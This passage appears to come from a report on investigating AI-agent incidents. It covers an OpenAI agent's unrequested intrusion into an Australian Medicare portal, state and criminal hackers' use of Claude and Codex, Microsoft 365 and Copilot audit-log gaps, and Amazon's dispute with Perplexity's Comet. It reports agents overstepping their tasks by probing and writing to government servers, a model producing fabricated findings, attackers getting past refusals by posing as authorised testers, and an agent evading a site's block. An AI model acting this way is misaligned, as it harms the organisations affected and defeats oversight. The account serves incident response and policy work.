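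Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the choice of mailbox, and told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". OpenAI's choice is hard to defend because it had access to ministers and was reporting its own agent's intrusion, whereas a member of the public who finds a flaw may have no better address. According to HotNews.ro, the legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the email, though people reviewed and sent it. When asked about this at the hearing, Kwon had said he didn't think AI had been used but would check.

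The mailbox was nevertheless an official channel, and Services Australia was slow to deal with the email. It arrived early on a Thursday, but the cybersecurity team didn't see it until its "daily sweep" at 2.12pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later. A sweep at the same hour on Thursday should have caught it. The team began to validate the flaw on Monday, after the weekend. Analysts at the agency's round-the-clock operations centre worked on it overnight, and penetration testers helped to confirm it on Tuesday.

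The next delay was inside the government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. By then, the Australian Signals Directorate had known for about four days. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the incident before the government was ready.

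These failures matter less than OpenAI's. Services Australia took a day and a half to read the email and about four more days to confirm the flaw, whereas OpenAI took 30 days to send it. But a mailbox that staff read once a day would also delay the response to a more urgent warning, and an outside researcher with no other contacts would have to rely on it.

### Why Services Australia missed the intrusion

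When Albanese announced the breach, he promised that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The government later published the investigation's recommendations but not its findings, so there is no full official explanation.

The known facts suggest a partial explanation. The portal answers questions from anonymous members of the public, and the agent sent its instructions through the same public interface. It didn't log in, so there was no stolen password or strange account to trigger an alarm. It seems to have been active for about an hour and to have taken mostly small items: parts of program files and settings, a list of files and some aggregate statistics. The refused requests could have been a clue, but public websites refuse many requests every day.

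Software has long been able to detect unusual server behaviour, such as a server listing its own program files and creating new ones. Infobae describes the portal as old, and old systems often lack such protection. The unpublished findings might show whether this one had any.

In a 2023–24 report, the Auditor-General rated the design of Services Australia's procedures for managing cyber incidents only partly effective. The agency had no policy on managing such incidents and no documented approach to assessing threats and vulnerabilities. The ANAO, the national audit office, says the agency agreed to ten recommendations. It may have acted on all of them by 2026, so the audit can't explain this failure.

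At the hearing, Kwon agreed with the suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He had no way to know what the agency's logs contained, but his answer is plausible because nearly twelve weeks had passed without an alarm.

### What Australia could check for itself

Once Services Australia knew where to look, it could establish some facts from its own systems, but it had to rely on OpenAI for others, as in the pump case.

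| Question | Australia's own evidence | What OpenAI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Did the portal have a flaw? | Its own tests, which confirmed the flaw by 15 September | Where to look |
| When did the agent get in? | Server logs, if they went back to June | The time of the run |
| What did it read? | The requests, but perhaps not the replies | The replies, if the transcript is complete |
| What did it write? | A new file, if it was still on the server | Which file the agent had created, and why |
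| Whose agent was it? | A network address at most | The company, the model and the run |
| What was it trying to do? | Only what its requests suggested | The task and the agent's reasoning |
| Did agents reach other agencies? | Each agency's own logs | A list of agencies to warn |

In September, TechRadar reported that the agent had written files to an internal server and that exactly what it wrote was not public. OpenAI's email mentions only "a small test file", which the agent created and then read back. Intruders often do this to check whether they can write to a machine. If the file was still there, Services Australia could have confirmed its contents and creation time. To rule out other files, it would have needed a reliable record of changes to the server or a clean copy for comparison.

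The government's most reassuring claim, that the agent obtained no personal information, depends least on logs because, according to ITPro, the portal doesn't hold individual private or financial data. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, deleted data or established ongoing access. That review covers only the activity of OpenAI's agents. Other people could have used the same flaw before Services Australia fixed it, and only Australian evidence could reveal that. Albanese said in September that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network.

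Australia relied on OpenAI most to learn how many other agencies were involved. In New South Wales, an agent had accessed the crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool. Agents had also found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey results. OpenAI later added to the list a fire-history service run by the New South Wales parks authority. A model researching wildfires had used crafted queries to work out details of the service's database that weren't supposed to be public.

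Reports of the number of websites involved range from three to at least five. The counts may differ partly because some include the Institute of Health and Welfare, where the attempt failed, and partly because OpenAI added incidents later. The Victorian agency might have seen a valid key in use, and the parks authority might have seen some strange queries, but neither had much reason to connect what it saw with a Medicare website in Canberra. OpenAI could make the connection because it had the transcripts from all these runs.

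### The taskforce, the hearing and the police

The government set up a taskforce to investigate the incident, review how Australia handles AI-related cyber incidents and consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also led a "rapid review". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the department worked with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, among others. Involving Services Australia makes sense because it holds the server logs, but it also meant that the agency helped to review its own failure to detect the intrusion. Publishing the findings would have let outsiders judge whether the review was frank about that failure.

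The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September and announced its own Australian task force. On 6 October, Kwon appeared before parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and said OpenAI had found no Australian cases beyond those already public. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

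HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, while Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which relays the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation is not a finding that the access was lawful. The victim, a government agency, could presumably have reported one.

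### The recommendations of 10 November

On 10 November, Albanese released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover models that misbehave as well as cyber incidents. Another is to explore protections for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses. Such protections could help with delays like this one, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason to keep checking its facts before reporting.

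The review also asks officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent harm that their models go on to cause. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

Albanese also announced a new regulator that could impose penalties. Companies would have six obligations, including reporting incidents rapidly, having their models independently evaluated, and maintaining security controls during development and use. The government would add the obligations to the Australian Standards for AI, which the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* had announced in July.

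EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations themselves create no new duty and set no start date. The government also hadn't fixed the length of the reporting period. Some reports nonetheless treated these matters as settled, including Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, which says the measures impose an immediate duty to report.

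A deadline that runs from discovery would have affected only the 30 days between discovery and notice. Under a hypothetical 72-hour limit for OpenAI to report, Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. Of the six obligations, the one on security controls comes closest to shortening the 54 days before discovery, provided the regulator takes it to include monitoring agents during tests.

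The review recommends that government bodies share information better. This might shorten the nine days that the news took to reach the Prime Minister's office, but it would still depend on someone reading the mailbox.

In September, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, hoped to introduce the bills before the end of the year and pass them in early 2027. By November, the government expected to introduce them in early 2027. In the meantime, according to Computertrends, companies can decide whether to disclose such incidents.

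## Attackers who use hosted AI agents: what the provider sees and what the victim sees

Some agents break into systems because the person running them wants them to, unlike the agents in the earlier cases, which went further than anyone had asked. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the provider's machines and customers reach it over the internet, the attacker has to deceive both the victim and the provider. The provider can then learn far more from its records than the victim can from its own, but the provider has to work out which of its many customers is the attacker.

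### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of customers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

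The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in.

Anthropic didn't have the framework's logs because the framework belonged to the attackers. But Anthropic could see the instructions and the code Claude wrote. Because tool results go back to the model, it could also see much of what the tools returned and some of the stolen data.

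Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team studying dangerous capabilities in models, described the detection to Congress that December. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the attackers spread the work over many accounts so that each part looked harmless by itself. One of Anthropic's automated detection systems prompted a human investigation within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm. Mapping the campaign took another ten days.

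So up to 24 days passed between the first confirmed attack and the end of the investigation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents. A warning even a few days later couldn't have stopped such a theft, but the victim could still have replaced stolen credentials and closed any accounts the intruders had created.

Some of Claude's output was also made up or overstated, including credentials that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries. The attackers had to check this output, and an investigator would have to check it against the targets' logs. Anthropic says its investigation validated the successful intrusions, but doesn't explain how.

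### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak, the activity reached thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Much more text went into the model than came out, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

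This is good evidence that software was driving the attack, but the percentage depends on what one counts. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. If the two-minute review went with the one-hour run and the ten-minute review with the four-hour run, the operator accounted for 3 or 4 percent of the total time, much less than the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic attributes to people.

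These figures don't seem to include the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said people had done it, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. That estimate is also rough, but easier to interpret than the percentage.

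### What the targets could see

The attackers mostly used common open-source security tools, running them on machines they controlled. A target's logs could have shown scans, logins with stolen credentials, a new account and some large database queries. A well-defended target might have caught these familiar signs of an intrusion. But the connections would have come from the attackers' network, not Anthropic's, so the logs might not have shown that Claude was involved.

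Anthropic was able to say more about who was responsible. Graham gave three reasons for Anthropic's "high confidence" that the Chinese state was involved: the network the group used to hide its connections, its choice of targets, and its working pattern, which matched the Chinese workday and stopped for lunch and national holidays. Klein added that the group didn't work weekends, and said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

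Office hours alone are weak evidence, since several countries share China's time zone and anyone can keep a false schedule. The holidays narrow the possibilities somewhat. A target would have found this pattern hard to see, because Claude could keep working for hours after its operator approved a step, but the provider could check when the operator gave instructions.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group had little reason to use an American model whose provider was likely to catch it. She suggested that the group wanted publicity. Graham thinks the group used Claude because American models were the best available. This explanation assumes less about the group's motives.

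### The missing indicators

Anthropic's 2025 report contains no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations could look for in their own logs. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it therefore gave defenders nothing to act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the account "made up".

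Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted different evidence: prompts, code samples, failures and the number of times people had to intervene.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress under oath that these partners included other leading AI developers.

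That answers part of the criticism, since a partner could search its logs. A chemical manufacturer without an agreement still could not, and outside researchers had nothing to test. Anthropic had banned the accounts long before November, so the attackers already knew it had found them, and it could probably have published at least a partial list.

Even a full list wouldn't have settled the argument about how much of the work Claude had done. Network addresses could have helped confirm that intrusions took place and that several had a common source, but outsiders would have needed the kind of evidence Easterly asked for to judge the extent of automation.

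Anthropic has since become more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for most of its hacking cases. It also connects one Russian spying operation to a group that others had already described publicly, and notes that Microsoft reported on one of the methods in July. Outsiders can compare these accounts, which they couldn't do for GTG-1002.

### Session logs on a captured server

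The research group OALABS obtained an attacker's records without any provider's help. Its *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026) describes a friend's server that an attacker had taken over and was using to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the attacker's working directory, which contained more than 1,000 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, along with files documenting the breach of at least 14 companies.

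The models were hosted, but the harnesses ran on the captured server and saved their transcripts there. OALABS could therefore read the attacker's prompts alongside the models' reasoning and tool calls, and see how the attacker and the models divided the work. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes OALABS's finding that the attacker often gave only vague instructions and left Claude to fill in the rest.

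The transcripts also contained evidence of intent. The attacker described everything as an authorised security test, and across all those sessions Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. But the attacker asked Claude what ransom the stolen data might bring, and Claude ranked the companies in a report called "Goldmine". According to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, the logs revealed the attacker's identity and location, in Addis Ababa.

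The friend who found these records owned a server that the attacker used along the way. The 14 companies would have had only their own logs, unless someone gave them the transcripts. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have seen the attacker's use of their own model, but not the whole sequence.

Other attackers have left similar records. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes chat logs that security researchers at Cisco Talos collected after hackers accidentally exposed them online. One set of logs in Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* shows that a model drafted a misleading email campaign, but not that anyone sent the emails. Investigators could check that on the recipients' mail servers.

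In another case, Talos recovered only the attacker's standing instructions for the agent, the tools and their output. From these it established that the purpose was to steal credentials, and from notes in French it judged with medium confidence that the attacker spoke French. It had no transcript, so it couldn't see the conversation in which the attacker and the agent had built the tools. Such collections probably overrepresent careless attackers, since careful ones leave fewer logs for researchers to find.

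### When the account belongs to another victim

OALABS noticed that the Claude installation on the server had been in use for months before the attack. It had belonged to a web developer, whose machine the attacker broke into on 2 February 2026. The attacker copied the whole set-up two weeks later. The directory therefore held sessions from both people, and an investigator who assumed a single user could have blamed the developer for the break-ins. Anthropic's account records might have pointed to the developer too.

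Anthropic reports that attackers now often steal API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. A stolen key gives the attacker free use of the model, and the provider records the activity as the key owner's. One activist hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

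Identifying the account is only a first step towards attribution. The provider also has to find out whether the customer's usual activity changed, where the new requests came from and whether they fit the customer's business. Otherwise it may accuse or cut off a company that it should warn about a hijacked account.

Another group of attackers sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the buyers' requests to a different model. The buyers' own records might therefore have named the wrong model and provider.

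### A model on the attacker's own machines

An attacker can avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. No company then holds a transcript, watches for suspicious requests or can ban the attacker. Where the model runs matters more than whether its weights are open, because a company that hosts an open-weight model still has records of its use.

The victim still has its server logs, but even Hugging Face couldn't at first name the model that attacked it. Investigators have to rely on older methods, such as tracing network addresses and payments or waiting for the attacker to make a mistake. If the attacker rents the computers, the cloud host will have billing records. The harness may still write a transcript, but somebody has to seize the machine to read it.

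Talos saw one attacker switch from a model that refused a task to an uncensored one that completed it. OALABS thinks less restricted models such as Kimi, from a Chinese developer, could probably do what the attacker it reported on did with Claude and Codex. Providers' threat reports can't show how often attackers turn to such models, because they mostly describe people who used the provider's own service and got caught.

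| | Hosted model, provider investigates | Hosted model, someone captures the session logs | Open-weight model on the attacker's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The provider's monitoring or the victim's alerts | The same, or a chance find of the logs | The victim's alerts or a tip |
| Reconstruction | The provider's call log, checked against the victim's logs | Prompts, tool calls and results, checked the same way | The victim's and intermediaries' logs |
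| Attribution | Accounts, connections and working hours, unless the account is stolen | Names and habits in the logs, which may mix several users | Network addresses, payments and mistakes |

### How providers pass on what they know

A provider can warn a victim directly if the prompts or tool results identify it. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate", which leaves it unclear whether it told all of the roughly 30 targets or only those the group had breached. A target that kept the attackers out would also have had reason to check its logs, since the group might have tried another way in.

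Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes sharing findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". The company says it also contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases. Both statements leave the company to decide who hears about an attack and how much they learn.

Providers also get information from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who had studied it from outside. The investigators had evidence of what the operation published, and Anthropic could see how an account was using Claude to produce it.

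Sharing information between providers matters because attackers use several models. Anthropic gave the GTG-1002 indicators to other AI developers so they could look for the same group among their own customers. At the December 2025 hearing, Graham asked for stronger channels between AI developers and the US government, like those that exist for critical infrastructure. Representative Shri Thanedar pointed out that the 2015 law protecting companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month, and called for a ten-year extension.

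Public reports reach organisations that have no agreement with a provider, but they arrive late. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes cases that the company disrupted as early as December 2025. By the time a report is published, attackers may have abandoned the addresses it lists. They may also have changed their malware, as the Russian spying group's agents did whenever security software detected it. The listed addresses are probably more useful for finding an old intrusion than for blocking a new one, provided the victim has kept logs from the time of the intrusion.

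## Microsoft 365: customers who depend on the vendor's audit log

Companies also need evidence about the AI agents they use every day. When a company rents office software, the vendor's agent works on the company's documents, and the company learns what the agent did mainly from the vendor's audit log, a record of actions in the company's account. The vendor decides what the log includes, how long to keep the entries and which customers can read them. The best-documented example of how this affects customers comes from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of email, documents and office programs, and doesn't involve AI.

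### The email theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China broke into Microsoft-hosted mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

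The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. Its security staff had listed the applications that normally read the department's mail and written a rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something unusual accessed it. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged on 16 June could have been normal. Staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

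The department could read this log only because it had bought a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, imitated their method and concluded that the attackers couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the log. But the licence alone would not have been enough to find those entries. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult.

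The Commerce Department had no premium licence and learned of the theft from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft initially dated the theft to 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed the first access on 6 June. Microsoft switched on premium logging for Commerce, but it couldn't supply entries for earlier activity because it had never collected them. Commerce received parts of another log and some network addresses to search for, but not enough for a complete assessment. The British victims had no premium logs either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

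In the pump case, both sides had records that they might delete too soon. But Commerce's mailbox records were never created, so neither a court order nor buying the licence later could have produced them.

Microsoft's own records had gaps too. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so it may have missed earlier access. It also had no logs showing how or when the group stole the key, and nine months later it was still investigating 46 hypotheses about the theft.

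### How the paid log became a standard one

The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted cloud companies to stop charging extra for security logs. It recommended that they record all access to customers' business data, including the companies' own access, keep the records for at least six months and let customers see them at no extra cost.

By then, Microsoft had already promised to give standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data that had required the premium service. It announced this on 19 July 2023 in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, along with a plan to double the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The changes were to begin in September.

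The longer retention period arrived before the expanded logs. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) quotes Nathan McNulty, a security architect, who reported in October that standard customers wouldn't get MailItemsAccessed until September 2024. In early 2024, CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the expanded logs, whatever their licence. Microsoft (2024) scheduled the general release for late June to mid-September, about a year after it had promised the logs.

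Customers that had customised their mailbox auditing still had to add the new record types themselves. Microsoft also warned customers who copied the logs into their own security systems that the volume could grow up to tenfold, with unexpected costs. CISA (2025) later published a step-by-step guide to using the new logs, which should help organisations without the State Department's experience.

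Even 180 days can be too short. After the theft, Microsoft advised customers to check their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), noted that customers on the standard licence could no longer see logs from before June 2023, and premium customers could go back only to September 2022. Only customers who had been copying their logs elsewhere since 2021 could check the whole period.

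### What Copilot left out of the log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise any file the signed-in user is allowed to open. Microsoft records users' interactions with Copilot in its standard audit log. Each record should name the files that Copilot used.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity training company Pistachio, noticed that some audit records of Copilot's activity didn't name the file it had used. He was trying to trigger log entries to test a feature his company was developing. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he explains that he could reproduce the problem by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. His post calls the resulting log "empty", but according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the log recorded the interaction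 and left out the file's name.

An employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files without the log showing which ones. The log could also miss files by accident, since a user might have an innocent reason for asking for a summary without a link. Copilot hadn't given anyone access to files they weren't allowed to open.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft was still trying to reproduce the problem, according to its tracking page. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August, 44 days after his discovery. But Microsoft could have acted much sooner. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had drawn attention to the faulty logging at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

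### Why customers could not repair the old records

On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a known flaw. Its first reason was that customers didn't have to install anything. When Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's policy, the company replied that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that the second reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong.

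He has a good case, because customers needed to know that their older records might be incomplete, even though they didn't need to install the fix. Suppose a company had investigated a leak in June 2025 and cleared an employee because the log showed no sensitive files in her Copilot sessions. A notice would have given it a reason to reopen the investigation. In its 2024 review, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended that cloud companies disclose all vulnerabilities through the CVE system, including those that require no action from customers.

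A notice wouldn't have restored the missing file names, because Copilot had opened the files on Microsoft's systems and Microsoft hadn't logged their names. Customers also had no second entry to check. The log records an ordinary file access when a person opens a file directly, but only a Copilot record when Copilot opens it. Customers couldn't easily pick out the faulty records either, because Copilot presumably also creates a record with no file name when it answers a question without opening a file.

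Investigators might still have recovered something from the separate compliance records that Microsoft stores in users' mailboxes. Office 365 IT Pros examined some of these records after the fix and found the full text of Copilot's responses and a list of the files it had consulted. The list seems to be a recent addition, but if older records held the responses, someone who knew the company's documents could read a summary and perhaps recognise its source. That might work when investigating one suspect, but it would be impractical for correcting a whole company's log.

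Much of the log had also expired. A customer with the standard 180-day retention period who read Korman's post on 19 August 2025 could look back only to 20 February, six months after Bargury's talk.

Office 365 IT Pros tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise the news about its own audit records, without a link or a reference. This time, the audit record listed the files. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one prompt, and another Microsoft logging fix didn't last.

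### Checking the log against the manual

Korman found the gap by chance. A more reliable way to find gaps is to perform every action that the vendor claims to log and then look for the entries. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for the entries, but four types never appeared.

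One of the four should have recorded changes to the agent's login requirements, and another should have recorded changes to its conversation logging setting. Somebody with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. The standard Copilot record covers only users who have logged in, so it would have missed the anonymous ones.

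Microsoft fixed all four by early October, and Datadog confirmed this. In November two of them were missing again. One later reappeared intermittently, but by March 2026 neither was reliable, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth type, which Microsoft said was working as intended, and Microsoft corrected its documentation to resolve the discrepancy.

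### What administrators can record in 2026

Two of Anthropic's agents, Claude Code and Cowork, often run on an employee's computer. Cowork is for general office work. MintMCP, a vendor of competing controls, reported that Anthropic originally left Cowork out of its audit logs, its data exports and its Compliance API, which a customer's compliance staff use to retrieve records. Anthropic advised customers not to use Cowork for regulated work.

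According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, enterprise customers can now retrieve transcripts from both agents, although the feature is still in beta. Administrators can also export events to their own systems through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | Anthropic's Compliance API | Anthropic's OpenTelemetry export |
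|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Customers with standard auditing | Enterprise customers, in beta for these agents | Team and Enterprise customers, for Cowork |
| On by default | Yes, if the organisation has enabled auditing | No | No |
| Main contents | The interaction and the files used; response text is in separate compliance records | Prompts, responses, tool calls, user, session IDs and times | Prompts, responses, tool use and errors, depending on settings |
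| Model's reasoning | Not among the contents described above | Not listed | Not listed |
| Who stores it | Microsoft, for 180 days as standard | Anthropic, under the customer's retention settings | The customer, for as long as it chooses |

None of these lists includes the model's reasoning, so an investigator may learn which file an agent opened but have to guess why.

On the captured server that OALABS studied, Claude Code had saved its transcripts on the machine where it ran. An employee or intruder who controls such a machine can delete them. The Compliance API returns a copy from Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic captures transcripts of local sessions only while a customer has the API switched on, and it warns that earlier gaps cannot be filled. A company that switches the API on after an incident will be in the same position as the Commerce Department.

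The coverage also leaves out Claude Code on the web, Claude Code used through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. If a company's programmers use Claude Code through Amazon, a search of the API will find no sessions, and an administrator who doesn't know about the gap may conclude that nobody used Claude Code.

The announcement mentions tool calls that use web tools and MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside services. It doesn't mention commands that the agent runs on the employee's computer, which are often a coding agent's most important actions. An administrator could check whether the transcript includes these commands by using Datadog's method, which is to have the agent run a harmless command and then look for it in the transcript.

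The OpenTelemetry export also shows which files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person approved each action or the software did so automatically, according to Cribl's *Stop guessing what your AI did*, a post from a company that sells tools for such data. But Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that Cowork sends no events until an administrator chooses a destination. The events include users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, whatever the content settings, so the customer has to protect this log as well. CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan* adds that a company can prevent employees from overriding its settings for Claude Code, but that Anthropic doesn't consider the export a replacement for audit logs.

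Customers may still have to pay extra for some records. Microsoft charges for audit logs of non-Microsoft AI applications based on usage, and keeps those logs for 180 days.

### Zero data retention

Some customers don't want the vendor to keep any record. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the model's provider processes the customer's text but does not store it after returning the answer. A contract may still let the provider keep text it needs for legal reasons or to investigate abuse, and the provider will usually have billing records.

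Such a contract makes sense for a hospital or a law firm, because hackers can't steal text the provider no longer has, and a court can't order the provider to produce it. Ordinary logs also carry legal risks. Office 365 IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

Under the same contract, the provider keeps no copy of the evidence. Suppose the agent that reserved the forty pumps had belonged to a customer with zero data retention. The supplier could give the provider the confirmation number, but the provider would have no stored text to search. It might be able to see which accounts were active that afternoon, but there could be thousands. Only the customer's own transcript could link the reservation to a run.

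The provider can still screen requests as they arrive, but it can't search old transcripts, which is how Anthropic found its April incidents. Attackers would like the same protection, so a provider has good reason to offer these contracts only to customers it has checked.

The customer chooses this arrangement, but it also disadvantages the supplier, who never agreed to it. The supplier may depend entirely on the customer for a transcript that would embarrass the customer. A better contract would require the customer to keep its agents' transcripts on its own systems for a fixed period, such as six months, or longer if the law requires it. An investigator could then search the transcripts without the provider having to hold confidential text.

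## Amazon v. Perplexity and proposals for agents to identify themselves

A company that rents an AI agent can ask the vendor for its logs, but a website the agent visits usually has only its own logs, which may not show that the visitor was an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this problem. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant, which can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself, and Perplexity refused.

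### What Amazon's servers see

McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* in support of Perplexity, on behalf of a digital rights group, the browser maker Mozilla and others. In their description of Comet, an ordinary web browser runs on the customer's computer with the Assistant inside it, while the AI models run on Perplexity's servers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court's description of a search, in which the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity returns instructions on how to navigate the site, and only the browser contacts Amazon.

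A website normally has four clues to who is visiting, and with Comet they mostly point to a human customer. The network address belongs to the customer's internet connection, whereas in the pump case it belonged to a cloud host, which suggested a program. The user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser, is the same one Google Chrome sends. The cookie, a unique string that Amazon gives the browser at login and the browser sends back with each later request, is genuine because the Assistant works in the customer's logged-in browser. The fourth clue is timing, since a program may click more regularly than a person, but the Assistant has to wait for instructions, so it needn't be suspiciously fast.

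Amazon had faced the reverse problem a year earlier. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. Those accounts identified Perplexity rather than the customers, who could then have trouble returning products. With Comet, the account identifies the customer but not Perplexity.

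### How Amazon says it recognised Comet

According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, engineers used forensic analysis of network traffic and browser data to separate the agent's "browser fingerprint" from ordinary customers' activity. A browser fingerprint is a combination of technical details, such as the order in which a browser sends its headers, how it sets up an encrypted connection, and which fonts and screen size it reports. Thousands of browsers may share any one detail, but far fewer share all of them.

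The quoted passages don't include the details that allowed Amazon to identify Comet. Amazon has good reason to keep them secret, because Perplexity could change them. Perplexity seems to have done something like this in August 2025. Amazon blocked Comet on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past the block. Amazon then had to trace the agent again.

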